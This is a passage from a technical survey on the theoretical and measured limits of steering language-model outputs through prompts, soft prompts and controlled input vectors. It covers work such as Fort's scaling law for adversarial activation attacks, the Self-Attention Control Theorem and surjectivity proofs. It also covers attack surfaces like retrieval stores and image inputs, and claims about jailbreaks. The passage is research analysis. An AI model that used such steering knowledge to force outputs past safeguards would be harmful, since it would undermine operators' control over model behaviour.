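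Kuratov and colleagues found that the vector removed almost the same amount of the model's uncertainty about the text in both cases, about 4,870 bits on average for books and 4,540 for random words. The model can reproduce longer passages from books because each token is less surprising to it and so uses less of the vector's capacity. It reproduces a text perfectly when the text's total surprise is within that capacity. For the smaller Llama-3.2-1B, the capacity was about 2,120 bits for books, which is 6.5% of the nominal 32,768 bits but as much as 125 freely chosen tokens could supply. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and 16 vectors were enough for a text of 7,168 tokens.

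These figures somewhat overstate how much text greedy decoding would reproduce. They require the model to predict 99% of tokens correctly when it is given the true text up to each point. That allows about 15 errors in 1,568 tokens, and in real generation one early error can make the rest of the text wrong. *Memory Tokens* (2025) reports that greedy decoding did regenerate whole texts from one learned vector when training had reached a perfect fit.

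Feeding each generated token back into the model helps but is not essential. Mezentsev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring the Latent Capacity of LLMs for One-Step Text Generation*, trained two vectors, placed one at the start, and filled the remaining positions with copies of the other. The model then predicted every token of the text in a single pass, without reading any of its own output. Llama-3.1-8B produced up to 724 tokens of natural text this way. For natural text, this method typically recovered about half as much information as step-by-step generation, though sometimes only a fifth as much.

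Copying one vector into every position failed even for two-token texts. Mezentsev and Oseledets suggest that the model may need a distinct first vector for attention to concentrate on. Another, simpler obstacle is that attention takes a weighted average, and an average of identical vectors is the same vector whatever the weights. So in a model like Llama, where a token's position affects only those weights, every position must give the same output.

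### A scaling law for controlled vectors

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, measured how the length of forced text grows with the number of vectors an attacker controls. Fort took a random context, let an optimizer add anything to the vectors of its first $a$ tokens just after the embedding layer, and tried to force a continuation of random tokens. The longest continuation grew in proportion to the number of controlled vectors:

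$$t_{\max} = \kappa a.$$

The constant $\kappa$ was 24 for the smallest Pythia model tested, which has 70 million parameters, and between about 119 and 128 for Pythia-1.4B, depending on the set of experiments. With eight vectors, the attacker could force about 1,000 tokens. If the same change had to force different continuations from $n$ contexts at once, each continuation could be only $1/n$ as long, consistent with the tradeoff for a standing instruction. If the attacker controlled only a fraction of each vector's numbers, the length fell to the same fraction.

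The definition of $t_{\max}$ is fairly loose. Fort defines it as the target length at which the success rate falls to 50%, but describes that rate in some places as the share of successful attacks and in others as the share of correct target tokens. Exact control is therefore not reliable at that length.

Even so, the results agree reasonably well with the other experiments on random text, especially for the two larger Pythia models:

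| Model | Kuratov and colleagues: one vector, random words | Fort: one vector, random tokens | Mezentsev and Oseledets: two vectors, single pass, random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 65 | 36 | 90 |
| Pythia-410M | 72 | 70 | 92 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 139 | 128 | 90 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 792 | not tested | 512 |

Fort's explanation is that control depends on the number of bits the attacker sets. If it takes $\chi$ input bits to fix one output bit, a model with vectors of $d$ numbers at $p$ bits each should have

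$$\kappa = \frac{dp}{\chi \log_2 V}.$$

Across the Pythia models, $\chi$ was between 15 and 25, which Fort calls surprisingly constant. But Phi-1, a Microsoft model with vectors as wide as Pythia-1.4B's, had a $\chi$ of 49 and allowed only a third as much control. Vector width limits how much control an attacker can have, but how close the attacker can get to that limit depends on something about the model's training or architecture.

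Fort also attacked the 70-million-parameter model by replacing the first tokens of a 40-token context. Forcing one random token took about 12 replacements, two took 17 and four took 33, or roughly eight input tokens per output token, far above the minimum of about one that counting allows. Part of the gap comes from the search, which chose the best token for each position in a single pass without revising earlier choices. Tokens were still more efficient than vectors per bit, with about 8 input bits fixing one output bit, compared with 22 for vectors. Fort attributes this to training, in which the model learned to respond to tokens but never saw arbitrary vectors.

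Forcing one fixed text is also easier than changing how a model behaves in general. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) studied a model trained to predict tosses of coins whose biases varied uniformly at random. Learned vectors placed before the input improved its predictions on new tasks, but none could make it predict optimally for a mixture of just two kinds of coin.

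Most users of commercial models can send only text, so they can influence the output only through their choice of tokens. Fort points to two kinds of system that expose the vectors directly. Some retrieval systems insert encoded documents into the model's internal state, and some models that accept images convert them into vectors and place these between the text vectors. Someone who controls the document store or the image may therefore have much more influence over the output than someone typing a prompt of the same length.

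## Proving that an attention layer cannot be steered to a target

Counting proves that most long texts can't be produced by any short prompt, but it can't show whether a particular text can be. Bhargava and colleagues prove a Self-Attention Control Theorem that applies to particular targets, but these are vectors inside the model rather than text, and the theorem covers only a single attention layer. Given the layer's weights and the imposed text, it gives a condition under which no choice of $k$ control vectors makes the layer output the target.

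### Splitting the output in two

The layer receives one vector for each position. The controller chooses the first $k$ vectors, the control rows, while the other $m$ vectors, the imposed rows, stay fixed. Three learned matrices, $W_q$, $W_{\text{key}}$ and $W_v$, turn each vector into a query, a key and a value. The layer scores how much position $i$ draws on position $j$ by taking the dot product of $i$'s query and $j$'s key and dividing it by $\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}$, where $d_{\text{key}}$ is the number of entries in a key. For each $i$, it exponentiates the scores, divides them by their total so that they add up to one, and uses them as weights in an average of the values.

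The target $Y^*$ has one row for each imposed position. The output at the control positions doesn't matter.

Take one imposed position $i$. Let $g_i$ be the sum of its exponentiated scores over the imposed positions, and $s_i$ the sum over the control positions. The output at $i$ is then

$$y_i = \frac{g_i}{g_i + s_i}\, t_i + \frac{s_i}{g_i + s_i}\, w_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the output the layer would give with no control rows at all, and $w_i$ is a weighted average of the control rows' values. With $g_i = 20$ and $s_i = 5$, for example, the output is 80% of $t_i$ plus 20% of $w_i$. The control rows can shrink $t_i$ and add a vector of their own, but they can't turn $t_i$ in another direction.

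### Deriving the condition

The proof bounds the size of the control part. The largest singular value of a matrix is the greatest factor by which the matrix can multiply a vector's length. Let $\sigma_q$, $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ and $\sigma_v$ be the largest singular values of the three matrices, $M_u$ the length of the longest control row, and $M_x$ the length of the longest imposed row. Each control value has length at most $\sigma_v M_u$, so their average $w_i$ does too.

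A dot product is at most the product of the two lengths. Every score that an imposed position gives a control position is therefore at most

$$\alpha = \frac{\sigma_q\, \sigma_{\text{key}}\, M_u M_x}{\sqrt{d_{\text{key}}}},$$

which means that $s_i \le k e^{\alpha}$.

Now split $t_i$ into a part along the target row and a part perpendicular to it. The perpendicular part, $t_i^{\perp}$, is the misaligned part of the uncontrolled output. If the layer outputs the target exactly, nothing perpendicular to the target can remain, so the control rows must cancel $t_i^{\perp}$. Both terms have the same denominator, which drops out:

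$$g_i \lVert t_i^{\perp} \rVert = s_i \lVert w_i^{\perp} \rVert \le k e^{\alpha} \sigma_v M_u.$$

Dividing by $g_i$ gives the theorem. The target is unreachable with $k$ control rows if, at any imposed position $i$,

$$\lVert t_i^{\perp} \rVert > k\gamma_i, \qquad \gamma_i = \frac{e^{\alpha}}{g_i}\, \sigma_v M_u.$$

One such position is enough to make the target unreachable, because the target specifies every row. The proof only works if the perpendicular part is taken row by row, since the control rows shrink each imposed row's output by a different factor. The paper's notation suggests taking it relative to the whole target matrix at once.

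### A case where it works and one where it doesn't

Suppose that every embedding has length 1 and that $\sigma_v = 1$, $\sigma_q = 2$, $\sigma_{\text{key}} = 4$ and $d_{\text{key}} = 64$. Then $\alpha = (2 \times 4)/8 = 1$. Let $g = 20$, as it would be for 20 imposed tokens that all score zero with each other. This gives

$$\gamma = \frac{e}{20} \approx 0.136.$$

If the misaligned part has length 0.5, three control tokens are too few to reach the target, because the threshold is only $3\gamma \approx 0.41$. A fourth token raises the threshold to 0.54, so the theorem no longer rules the target out.

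If $\sigma_{\text{key}}$ is ten times larger and $g$ stays at 20, then $\alpha = 10$ and $\gamma \approx 1{,}101$. The uncontrolled output is an average of values no longer than 1, so its misaligned part can't be longer than 1 either. Even one control token raises the threshold to more than a thousand times that limit, so the theorem excludes no targets. At this $\alpha$, if the imposed tokens still score zero with each other, the theorem can't exclude any target unless the imposed text has over 22,000 tokens per control token.

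The theorem's usefulness therefore depends on how large $\alpha$ is in real layers, but Bhargava and colleagues don't compute $\alpha$ or $\gamma$ for the Falcon and Llama models they study. Their experiments search for prompts and don't test the theorem. They warn that $\alpha$ is a worst case, which a real score reaches only if the query and key line up perfectly with the directions the matrices stretch most. The bound is loose if a layer has a few very large singular values and many small ones.

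### Where the bound loses precision

The threshold $k\gamma$ grows without limit as the controller adds tokens, but the control rows' share of the attention can't exceed 100%. With the numbers from the first example:

| Control tokens | Threshold $k\gamma$ | Largest possible share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.54 | 35% |
| 11 | 1.50 | 60% |
| 100 | 13.6 | 93% |

The two columns express the same condition, so this is not a flaw. The threshold applies to the misaligned part before the control rows shrink it. With four tokens, the misaligned part shrinks from 0.5 to 0.32, and the control part can be up to 0.35 long. An appendix to the paper proves that the two versions of the condition are equivalent.

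The theorem loses precision because it ignores the part of the output along the target. In the example, no value is longer than 1, so no output is longer than 1, however many tokens the controller adds. A target that points the same way as $t_i$ but is ten times as long has no misaligned part, so the theorem never excludes it, even when it is far longer than any output the layer can produce. The appendix adds a theorem about length, but it states only that an output whose length differs from the target's isn't the target. This is true of any two vectors and gives no way to compute whether a target is reachable.

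Counting both parts can change the answer a lot. Say the uncontrolled output is $(0.6, 0.5)$ and the target is $(0.8, 0)$, with all other entries zero. The misaligned part is 0.5, so the theorem requires at least four tokens. If the control rows take a share $a$ of the attention, their average value has to be

$$w = \frac{(0.8,\, 0) - (1-a)(0.6,\, 0.5)}{a}.$$

With four tokens, $a$ is at most 0.35 and $w$ would need a length of about 1.5, which is impossible. The required length falls to 1 only when $a$ reaches 0.59, which takes at least 11 tokens. Using the same assumptions fully therefore almost triples the minimum. Even 11 tokens may not be enough, because each control row has to both attract attention through its key and supply the right value, and one vector may not be able to do both.

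The paper also misreads its own formula in one place. Its discussion says that a larger $g_i$ lowers the threshold, which "may make reachability easier". A lower threshold excludes more targets. If $g$ rises from 20 to 40, $\gamma$ halves, and a misaligned part of 0.5 takes at least eight tokens instead of four. This also makes sense intuitively, since a large $g$ means that the imposed tokens attract a lot of attention from each other and leave less for the prompt. (Changing the imposed text to raise $g$ may of course change the misaligned part too.)

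### From one layer to a whole model

If $M_u$ is at least the length of the longest token embedding, the theorem also covers typed prompts, at least in the first layer.

After that it stops applying directly. The proof treats the imposed rows as fixed, but once the first layer has mixed the prompt into them, the second layer receives imposed rows that the controller has already changed. A real layer also has several attention heads, each with its own matrices, and the model adds their outputs to the residual stream and passes the result through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. Bhargava and colleagues call the analysis of several layers with these nonlinear steps an open problem. (Verification methods that follow whole sets of vectors through a network, which a later section covers, are one way to attack it.)

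Even a theorem about the last layer would not by itself show that no prompt produces "Tuesday". Many different final vectors make "Tuesday" the most probable next token, and a proof would have to exclude all of them, while the theorem excludes only one target vector at a time.

### What a learned prefix does to attention

Research on fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to a new task, has found similar limits. Some methods leave the weights unchanged and learn vectors to place before the input. In soft prompting, or prompt tuning, these vectors take the place of token embeddings at the model's input. Prefix-tuning sets the vectors at those positions in every layer.

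Every typed prompt corresponds to a soft prompt, and every soft prompt to a prefix, so a limit on what prefixes can do also applies to prompts. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves the second correspondence layer by layer. Under causal masking, the rule that keeps later text from changing earlier vectors, a prefix can store the vectors that the soft prompt would produce. This reasoning fails for a prompt placed after the imposed text, because the prompt's deeper vectors depend on that text.

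Petrov, Torr and Bibi, in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (2023), derive the same split of the output as Bhargava and colleagues but draw a different conclusion from it. A prefix reduces the attention on every token after it by the same proportion. Suppose an attention head at the last word of "The cart rolled down the" gives 40% of its attention to "cart" and 20% to "rolled". A prefix that attracts half of the attention reduces these to 20% and 10%. In the first layer, no prefix can make the head give more attention to "rolled" than to "cart". Besides this scaling, a prefix can only add a bias to the head's output. For a single prefix vector, the bias always points in the same direction. With $n$ prefix vectors, it lies in a space of at most $n$ dimensions.

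In practice, prefixes don't seem to use all of those dimensions. When Petrov and colleagues fed different inputs to models with learned prefixes, the attention over the prefix positions hardly changed. They suggest that it is hard for each prefix vector to both attract attention and set the direction of the bias. The same difficulty may raise the minimum in the example to more than 11 tokens.

The balance between prefix and content also depends on their lengths. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) uses the same formula to explain why a prefix changes attention patterns a great deal when it is long relative to the input but has too little influence when it is short. Yu and colleagues prove that, with high probability, a typed prompt much longer than the task makes the model give the same answer, copied from the prompt, to all queries that have the same length and last token. This could happen because,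 in the one-layer formula, $t_i$ disappears as the prompt's share of attention approaches 100%, so the imposed text affects the output only through the query of its last token.

### What prefixes can and cannot teach

To test whether fixed attention patterns matter in practice, Petrov and colleagues trained small transformers on simple tasks with numbers and then tried to adapt them. One model learned to sort ten digits in ascending order, and its single attention head attended to the smallest digits first. Sorting in descending order requires the head to attend to the largest digits first. Full fine-tuning achieved this, but a prefix did not.

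Other models learned four tasks: sorting in ascending order, sorting in descending order, adding one to every number and adding two. The input did not specify the task, so without a prefix the models guessed. In the table, "counting" means replacing each number with how often it occurs in the sequence. LoRA makes a small, structured change to the weights. In the last row, the LoRA update and the prefix had the same number of adjustable parameters.

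| Model's training | New task | With a learned prefix | With changed weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascending sort, 1 layer | Descending sort | 0% | 85% (full fine-tuning) |
| Four tasks, 1 layer | One of the four | 90% to 98% | High, no figure given |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Ascending sort, then add one | 93% | Not reported |
| Four tasks, 40 layers | Counting | 1% | Not reported |
| Four tasks, 4 layers | Counting | 0% | 92% (LoRA) |

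A prefix can select a skill the model already has or combine two such skills, but training a prefix didn't get these models to count. The failure at descending sort follows fairly directly from the theory, because that model has only one layer. The theory explains the counting failures less directly, because in a deeper model the bias that a prefix adds in one layer changes the inputs to the next. Petrov and colleagues work out this effect for two attention layers with nothing in between. In the second layer, a prefix can make a given content token receive more or less attention, so relative attention among content tokens changes. But a prefix can't change the rule by which a pair of tokens interact, whereas a change to the weights can. The counting results therefore show that training failed to find a good prefix for these models, and no theorem proves that none exists.

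Petrov and colleagues conclude that prompts can't steer a model towards new adversarial behaviour, and that successful jailbreaks show that safety training hides unwanted skills without removing them. The second claim is plausible, but the first rules out less than it seems to. A model trained on much of the Internet has far more skills to select and combine than one trained on four tasks with digits, and few harmful texts would require an attention pattern that such a model has never learned. Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that it is still unclear how far their limits apply to large models.

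### Two inputs that no single prompt can fix

*Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit on a prompt that has to work for two inputs at once, like a company's standing instructions. The limit holds for prompts of any length and vectors of any size.

Two inputs can end in the same token at the same position, as "The cart rolled down the" and "She walked slowly towards the" do if each word is one token. In a one-layer model, the final "the" produces the same query both times. If the same prompt precedes both inputs, that token gets the same weighted average of the prompt's values, so the prompt pushes both outputs in the same direction, although perhaps by different amounts. Wang and colleagues show how to choose the inputs and targets so that no single direction moves both outputs to their targets, which means no prompt can produce both.

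This argument avoids the Self-Attention Control Theorem's main weakness, its dependence on $\alpha$ and $M_u$, but it assumes that the three attention matrices have full rank and that only a limited set of inputs to the feed-forward network can lead to each target. The proof also covers only one layer and exact output vectors. In an experiment with ten-dimensional vectors and three such pairs of inputs, the error stopped falling once the soft prompt passed a certain length. Training the feed-forward network reduced the error almost to zero.

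Another theorem sets a minimum prompt length. For any one-layer transformer, some sets of $n$ examples take at least $n$ prompt vectors to memorize, where $n$ is smaller than $d$, the number of entries in a vector. Those $n$ vectors contain $nd$ adjustable numbers. LoRA can memorize $n$ examples with a number of parameters that also grows in proportion to $nd$, so this minimum doesn't by itself show that prompts are less efficient than LoRA.

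For deeper models, Wang and colleagues prove only a conditional result. If the attention block and the feed-forward network in every layer each shrink the distance between any two inputs by at least some fixed factor, then no prompt can make the model send two different inputs to the same output vector. This condition is hard to guarantee for real models. Their formula for how much an attention head might stretch distances contains the factor $1 + 8\sqrt{m}\,D^2\lVert W_{\text{key}}^{\top} W_q \rVert$, where $m$ is the sequence length and $D$ limits the size of the inputs. For 100 tokens, with $D$ and the matrix norm both equal to 1, this factor is 81, so $\sigma_v$ would have to be below $1/81$ to guarantee shrinking. Even if the condition holds, two different output vectors can yield the same next token.

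The condition does suggest that the size of the prompt vectors matters. When Wang and colleagues tuned a soft prompt for LLaMA 7B, its norm kept growing until the training loss levelled off. The Self-Attention Control Theorem also depends on size, since $M_u$ appears in both $\gamma$ and the exponent $\alpha$. Doubling the norm of the control vectors in the first example raises $\gamma$ from 0.136 to 0.74. This is possible only with learned vectors, because the token embeddings in a typed prompt have fixed norms.

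### Models built to obey their prompts

Other theorems show almost the opposite of these limits, that a prompt can make a transformer compute nearly anything, but they apply to transformers whose weights were chosen for that purpose.

Petrov and colleagues include two such constructions in their paper on limits. In one, a single learned vector makes the model write any chosen sequence of $N$ tokens. In the other, a single vector determines the model's one-token reply to every possible one-token input. A single typed token can't give such full control because there are too few tokens to choose from. Both models read the answers from a table stored in the vector, which ordinary trained models don't do. On LLaMA-7B, a trained model, trying all 32,000 tokens as one-token prompts gave 24,426 different completions. Varying one learned vector instead gave 46,812 different ten-token sequences, even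 though the search was not exhaustive.

Wang and colleagues also prove a universality theorem. They round all inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves only finitely many functions, and build a transformer that contains all of them. The prompt selects which function the transformer computes. The transformer has to be enormous, and a more precise approximation requires more layers.

*Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2024) gives a smaller construction, in which a single attention head can approximate any continuous function of one input vector of fixed length. Each prefix vector stores a location and the function's target value there. The head averages these values, giving the most weight to those whose locations are closest to the input. Adding prefix vectors makes the approximation more accurate. For functions of a whole sequence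 of $T$ vectors, $T + 2$ attention layers are enough.

This doesn't contradict the Self-Attention Control Theorem. The weights in the construction make content tokens give almost no attention to each other, so $g$ is close to zero, $\gamma$ is very large and the theorem rules nothing out. The input still affects the output, but only through its query.

The prefix may have to be extremely long. For inputs on a sphere of dimension $m \ge 8$, the length that Petrov and colleagues prove sufficient grows as $\epsilon^{-(10 + 14m + 4m^2)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the permitted error. For $m = 8$ the exponent is 378, so halving the error multiplies this length by about $10^{114}$. They note that a better proof might lower this bound. They also argue that typed tokens could encode the prefix vectors, which would extend the result to ordinary prompts and make it doubtful whether anyone could prevent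 such a model from misbehaving. But they consider their full construction highly unlikely to arise from training on real data, and they leave open which functions a prefix can make a real pretrained model approximate.

Later work has narrowed but not closed the gap between the two kinds of theorem. *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers* proves universality for transformers with one attention layer and one head. No prompt can make a one-layer model that meets Wang and colleagues' assumptions map their pairs of inputs exactly to the targets, so a universal one-layer model must break an assumption or only approximate the targets. *Fundamental Limits* also proves that the number of soft-prompt vectors needed to memorize arbitrary data can grow exponentially with the size of the inputs and the required precision.

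*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a transformer can memorize from a prompt grows at most linearly with the prompt's length. This fits the linear relationship that Fort measured between controlled vectors and forced tokens. The paper also proves that the amount of new information a prompt can give a transformer is limited, however long the prompt is, so the number of forced tokens must eventually level off as more vectors are controlled.

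## Finding which outputs the architecture excludes

The theorems about attention cover a single layer or depend on specially built weights. By contrast, Jiang and Haghtalab (2025) show in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* that a whole stack of ordinary transformer blocks can output any sequence of vectors if the controller can set every input vector freely. So if some text can't be produced, the reason must be that the controller can only choose tokens rather than arbitrary vectors, that part of the input is fixed, or that no final vector makes the output layer choose the right token.

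### Why every output vector has an input

Soatto and colleagues had to postulate that language models are surjective, meaning that every output comes from some input. A transformer block has an attention step followed by a feed-forward step. In most current models, both steps have the form

$$g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x.$$

Jiang and Haghtalab prove that the function $g(x) = f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) + x$ is surjective for every continuous $f$, meaning that every vector is the output of $g$ for some input. Here $f$ is the attention or feed-forward computation, and the added $x$ is the residual stream. Layer normalization, written LN, subtracts the average of a vector's entries, rescales the vector to a standard length, and applies a learned scale and shift to each entry.

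The proof uses normalization only to limit size. However long $x$ is, $\mathrm{LN}(x)$ stays inside a ball of fixed radius, and a continuous function on such a ball is bounded. So there is a number $M$ with $\lVert f(\mathrm{LN}(x)) \rVert \le M$ for every $x$. Now pick any target $y$. An input that produces it must satisfy

$$x = y - f(\mathrm{LN}(x)).$$

Call the right-hand side $F(x)$. The task is to find a fixed point of $F$, a vector that $F$ maps to itself. The length of $F(x)$ is at most $\lVert y \rVert + M$, so $F$ maps the ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M + 1$ into itself. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that a continuous map from a ball into itself has a fixed point, which is the input we wanted. (Layer normalization as defined here divides by zero when all entries are equal. Real implementations add a small constant that prevents this and makes the function continuous.)

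In one dimension, a sketch of a curve is enough to make the argument. Let $g(x) = x + 3\sin x$, where $3\sin x$ is the bounded term, and let the target be 10. The function is at most 10 at $x = 7$ and at least 10 at $x = 13$, so it equals 10 somewhere in between.

The same proof works for a whole sequence of vectors treated as one long vector, so it covers attention. A composition of surjective functions is surjective, so the result extends to a stack of any depth. It also holds for every choice of weights, so training cannot remove it.

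This makes the theorem less impressive than it sounds. If all the weights in the blocks are zero, the stack returns its input unchanged, which is also surjective. Even in a trained block, the input that produces $y$ lies within distance $M$ of $y$, because the two differ only by the bounded term. The controller therefore supplies an input close to the desired output, adjusted for what the layers will add.

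### Making GPT-2 output a news sentence

Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. They chose 45 targets: 20 sentences from *New York Times* articles published in 2025, and 25 strings of random words, from 2 to 50 words long. For each position in turn, they started with a vector of zeros and adjusted it with 200 steps of gradient descent to make the last layer's output match the target. The search took about ten seconds per token and succeeded for all 45 targets, including a 37-word news sentence that GPT-2 could not have seen in training.

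The experiment uses one freely chosen vector for every output token. This is an inefficient form of control, since Kuratov and colleagues got hundreds of tokens out of a single vector. Jiang and Haghtalab conclude that in copyright disputes, a model's ability to output a protected sentence is weak evidence about its training data if the input was unusual. That seems right for freely chosen vectors, but for typed prompts, the compression ratio of Schwarzschild and colleagues already guards against this problem.

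### Where surjectivity fails

Attention without normalization and the residual stream can leave some outputs unreachable. Jiang and Haghtalab call an architecture "almost always surjective" if, for all weights except a set of zero volume, every output outside a negligible set can be produced by some input. Softmax attention fails this test. A non-negligible share of possible weights therefore gives a layer with unreachable outputs, though not necessarily every attention layer has them.

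A case with two positions, and with single numbers in place of vectors, shows how this happens. Suppose each value equals its input, and the score of an input $a_2$ with itself is $-a_2^2$. The first position can attend only to itself, so its output $b_1$ equals its input $a_1$. If $b_1$ has to be 0, then $a_1$ is 0 as well, and the output at the second position is

$$b_2 = \frac{a_2\, e^{-a_2^2}}{1 + e^{-a_2^2}}.$$

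Increasing $a_2$ makes the value larger but sharply reduces its attention weight, so $b_2$ never exceeds about 0.28 and no input produces the pair $(0, 1)$. In a complete block, the residual stream adds $a_2$ back at full size, which removes this limit.

A two-layer feed-forward network on its own has a similar weakness. If it uses the ReLU activation, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and all the weights leading to an output entry are positive, that entry cannot fall below a fixed value.

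The negative result that matters most for language models is about generation. Each step of a block adds a bounded amount to the residual stream, so there is a number $C$ such that the whole stack moves the vector at any position by at most $C$. Suppose the controller chooses all the input vectors, the model outputs a vector $b_1$ at the last position, and the program feeds $b_1$ back in as the next input. The following output then satisfies

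$$\lVert b_2 - b_1 \rVert \le C.$$

A pair with $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2$ longer than $C$ is therefore unreachable for all weights and prompt lengths, so the two-step map is never surjective. The controller can no longer set the input at the position where the output appears. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that a common robot controller design built from the same blocks is almost always surjective. In that design, the network receives a new observation before each action, and whoever controls the observations can set that input.

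### Why the theorem doesn't cover typed prompts

Jiang and Haghtalab say that their theorems don't directly apply to attacks with ordinary prompts, which differ in several ways from the setting the theorems cover. They still read the theorems as evidence that safety training alone is not enough.

Prompts are discrete, so those up to a given length can produce only finitely many of the infinitely many final vectors. A particular token can still be reachable, because a prompt only has to produce one of the many final vectors that lead to it. But the theorem gives no reason to think that any prompt will.

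The theorem also assumes control over every position. In the experiments of Bhargava and colleagues, the imposed text comes last, and the model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last imposed position. The input vector there is fixed, so by the bound above, the final vector stays within $C$ of it. Surjectivity therefore fails in this setup even if the controller can place arbitrary vectors before the imposed text. After the first generated token, the model predicts each new token from the position of the token it has just generated.

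This bound gives an outer estimate of the outputs reachable in ordinary use, but it probably excludes nothing of interest. Whatever the prompt, the vector leaving the last block lies within $C$ of the input vector of some token in the vocabulary. Most models normalize that final vector before choosing a token, which discards its length and keeps its direction. If $C$ is greater than the length of the last token's input vector, the ball of radius $C$ around that input vector contains vectors pointing in every direction. Jiang and Haghtalab don't compute $C$ for a real model, but it is probably that large, because the layers have to turn a representation of the current token into a prediction of the next one, which should require moving it a long way.

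### Tokens that can never rank first

The output layer shows more precisely which outputs are excluded. It stores one vector $w_i$ for each token and computes the token's score, or logit, as the dot product $w_i \cdot h$ with the final vector $h$. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. Llama 3 70B has 128,256 tokens but only 8,192 entries in $h$, so the scores can't vary independently. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that a model with too few entries in $h$ can't match the true distribution of next words in every context. Greedy decoding only requires the right token to have the highest score, but even this can be impossible.

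Here is an invented output layer with four tokens and two entries in $h$:

| Token | Output vector | Score if $h = (0, 1)$ | Score if $h = (0, -1)$ | Score if $h = (1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hill | $(0, 2)$ | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| slope | $(-2, -1)$ | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| road | $(2, -1)$ | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Tuesday | $(0, 0.5)$ | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |

The vector for "Tuesday" is half of "hill" plus a quarter each of "slope" and "road". Its score is therefore always the same weighted average of their scores, and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. Even when $h$ points straight at "Tuesday", "hill" scores higher. Geometrically, "Tuesday" lies inside the convex hull of the other tokens, which here is the triangle with those three at its corners. Demeter, Kimmel and Downey (2020) proved in *Stolen Probability* that a token inside the hull always scores below some other token. Such a token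 can still appear under random decoding, though in this example the probability of "Tuesday" never exceeds about 26%.

Demeter and colleagues looked for such words in small language models that predate transformers. In one model with 200 entries in $h$, they classified 2,064 words as interior. The 500 interior words with the highest peak probabilities had an average peak of 0.1%, compared with 99% for the top 500 non-interior words. Their detection method was approximate, and they found fewer interior words when the vectors had more entries.

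Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, replaced this with an exact test. Token $t$ can rank first only if some $h$ satisfies

$$(w_i - w_t) \cdot h + (b_i - b_t) < 0 \quad \text{for every other token } i,$$

where $b_i$ is a constant that some models add to each score. These are linear inequalities, so a standard solver either finds such an $h$ or proves that there is none. Running the solver on every token would take too long, so Grivas and colleagues first try a quick search. It starts with $h = w_t$. If some other token wins, the search reflects $h$ across the plane on which the two tokens tie, and repeats this for up to 2,500 steps. Only the tokens that remain go to the solver.

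When the solver finds no solution, the result is exactly the kind of proof that the search for reachable outputs usually lacks. Every prompt and every imposed text can influence the next token only through $h$, so if no $h$ puts a token first, no text of any length will make the model choose it greedily. (The test does assume that every entry of $h$ lies between −100 and 100, which can matter in models that add the constants $b_i$.)

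However, the proofs exclude very little. Grivas and colleagues found no excluded tokens in any of seven language models, including GPT-2. Of 143 translation models, 13 had some, and all 13 came from one family of 32 models. The excluded tokens were mostly single characters and garbled strings, and only two were word stems. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) reports that the same check found none in two more transformer language models.

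This is because a point can stick out from the rest in more directions when there are more dimensions. Grivas and colleagues calculate that for 10,000 tokens with random output vectors, none should be inside the hull once the vectors have more than about 30 entries. Even two entries are enough if all the tokens lie on a circle, since each token is then a corner of the hull and comes first when $h$ points towards it. *Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that, for a vocabulary of any size, some output layer with two or more entries per vector can give the top token its correct probability to any precision. *Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even a random output layer can set the probabilities of a fairly large number of top tokens correctly.

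A model may fail to learn to produce a token even when its output layer permits it. Godey and Artzi built a toy language in which every text is one symbol repeated. With 131,072 symbols and 576 entries in $h$, a transformer failed to learn the language at any learning rate they tried, although suitable weights exist. They attribute the failure to the output layer, which blocks 95% to 99% of the training signal from reaching the rest of the network.

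### Scores confined to an ellipse

Virtually all current models normalize the final vector just before the output layer. Without the learned scale and shift, this places it on a sphere. The scale, the shift and the output layer then stretch, move and rotate the sphere, so the scores always lie on the surface of an ellipsoid, the higher-dimensional version of an ellipse. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, use this to identify which model produced a set of probabilities. In tests with four open models, the scores lay closer to their own model's ellipsoid than to any other by several orders of magnitude. (The small constant that prevents division by zero puts them very slightly inside the surface.)

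The ellipsoid is an outer estimate that excludes nearly all probability distributions but almost no tokens. Llama 3 70B's scores are a list of 128,256 numbers, but they lie on a surface with fewer than 8,192 dimensions, so nearly all lists of that length are impossible. Making $h$ longer or shorter doesn't change the order of the scores, and a sphere has a point in every direction. So in a model whose normalization adds no shift, any token that some $h$ puts first can also come first on the ellipsoid. A shift adds a constant to each token's score, and since $h$ can't grow to outweigh these constants, a few more tokens might be excluded.

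The fixed length limits how probable a token can become. Jiang and Haghtalab argue that surjectivity lets a controller make certain tokens as likely as desired, by producing a very long final vector that points towards the token, but this holds only for the output of the last block, before normalization resets the length. In a vocabulary of 50,000, if all the other tokens tie, a token's logit has to exceed theirs by about 10.8 for the token to reach a probability of one half, and the ellipsoid may not extend far enough to allow that. Anyone with the weights could calculate an upper limit on each token's probability, because the logarithm of that probability is a concave function of $h$, and maximizing it over a solid ball is a standard convex optimization problem. If the limit is below a chosen threshold $\theta$, no prompt can make the token that likely.

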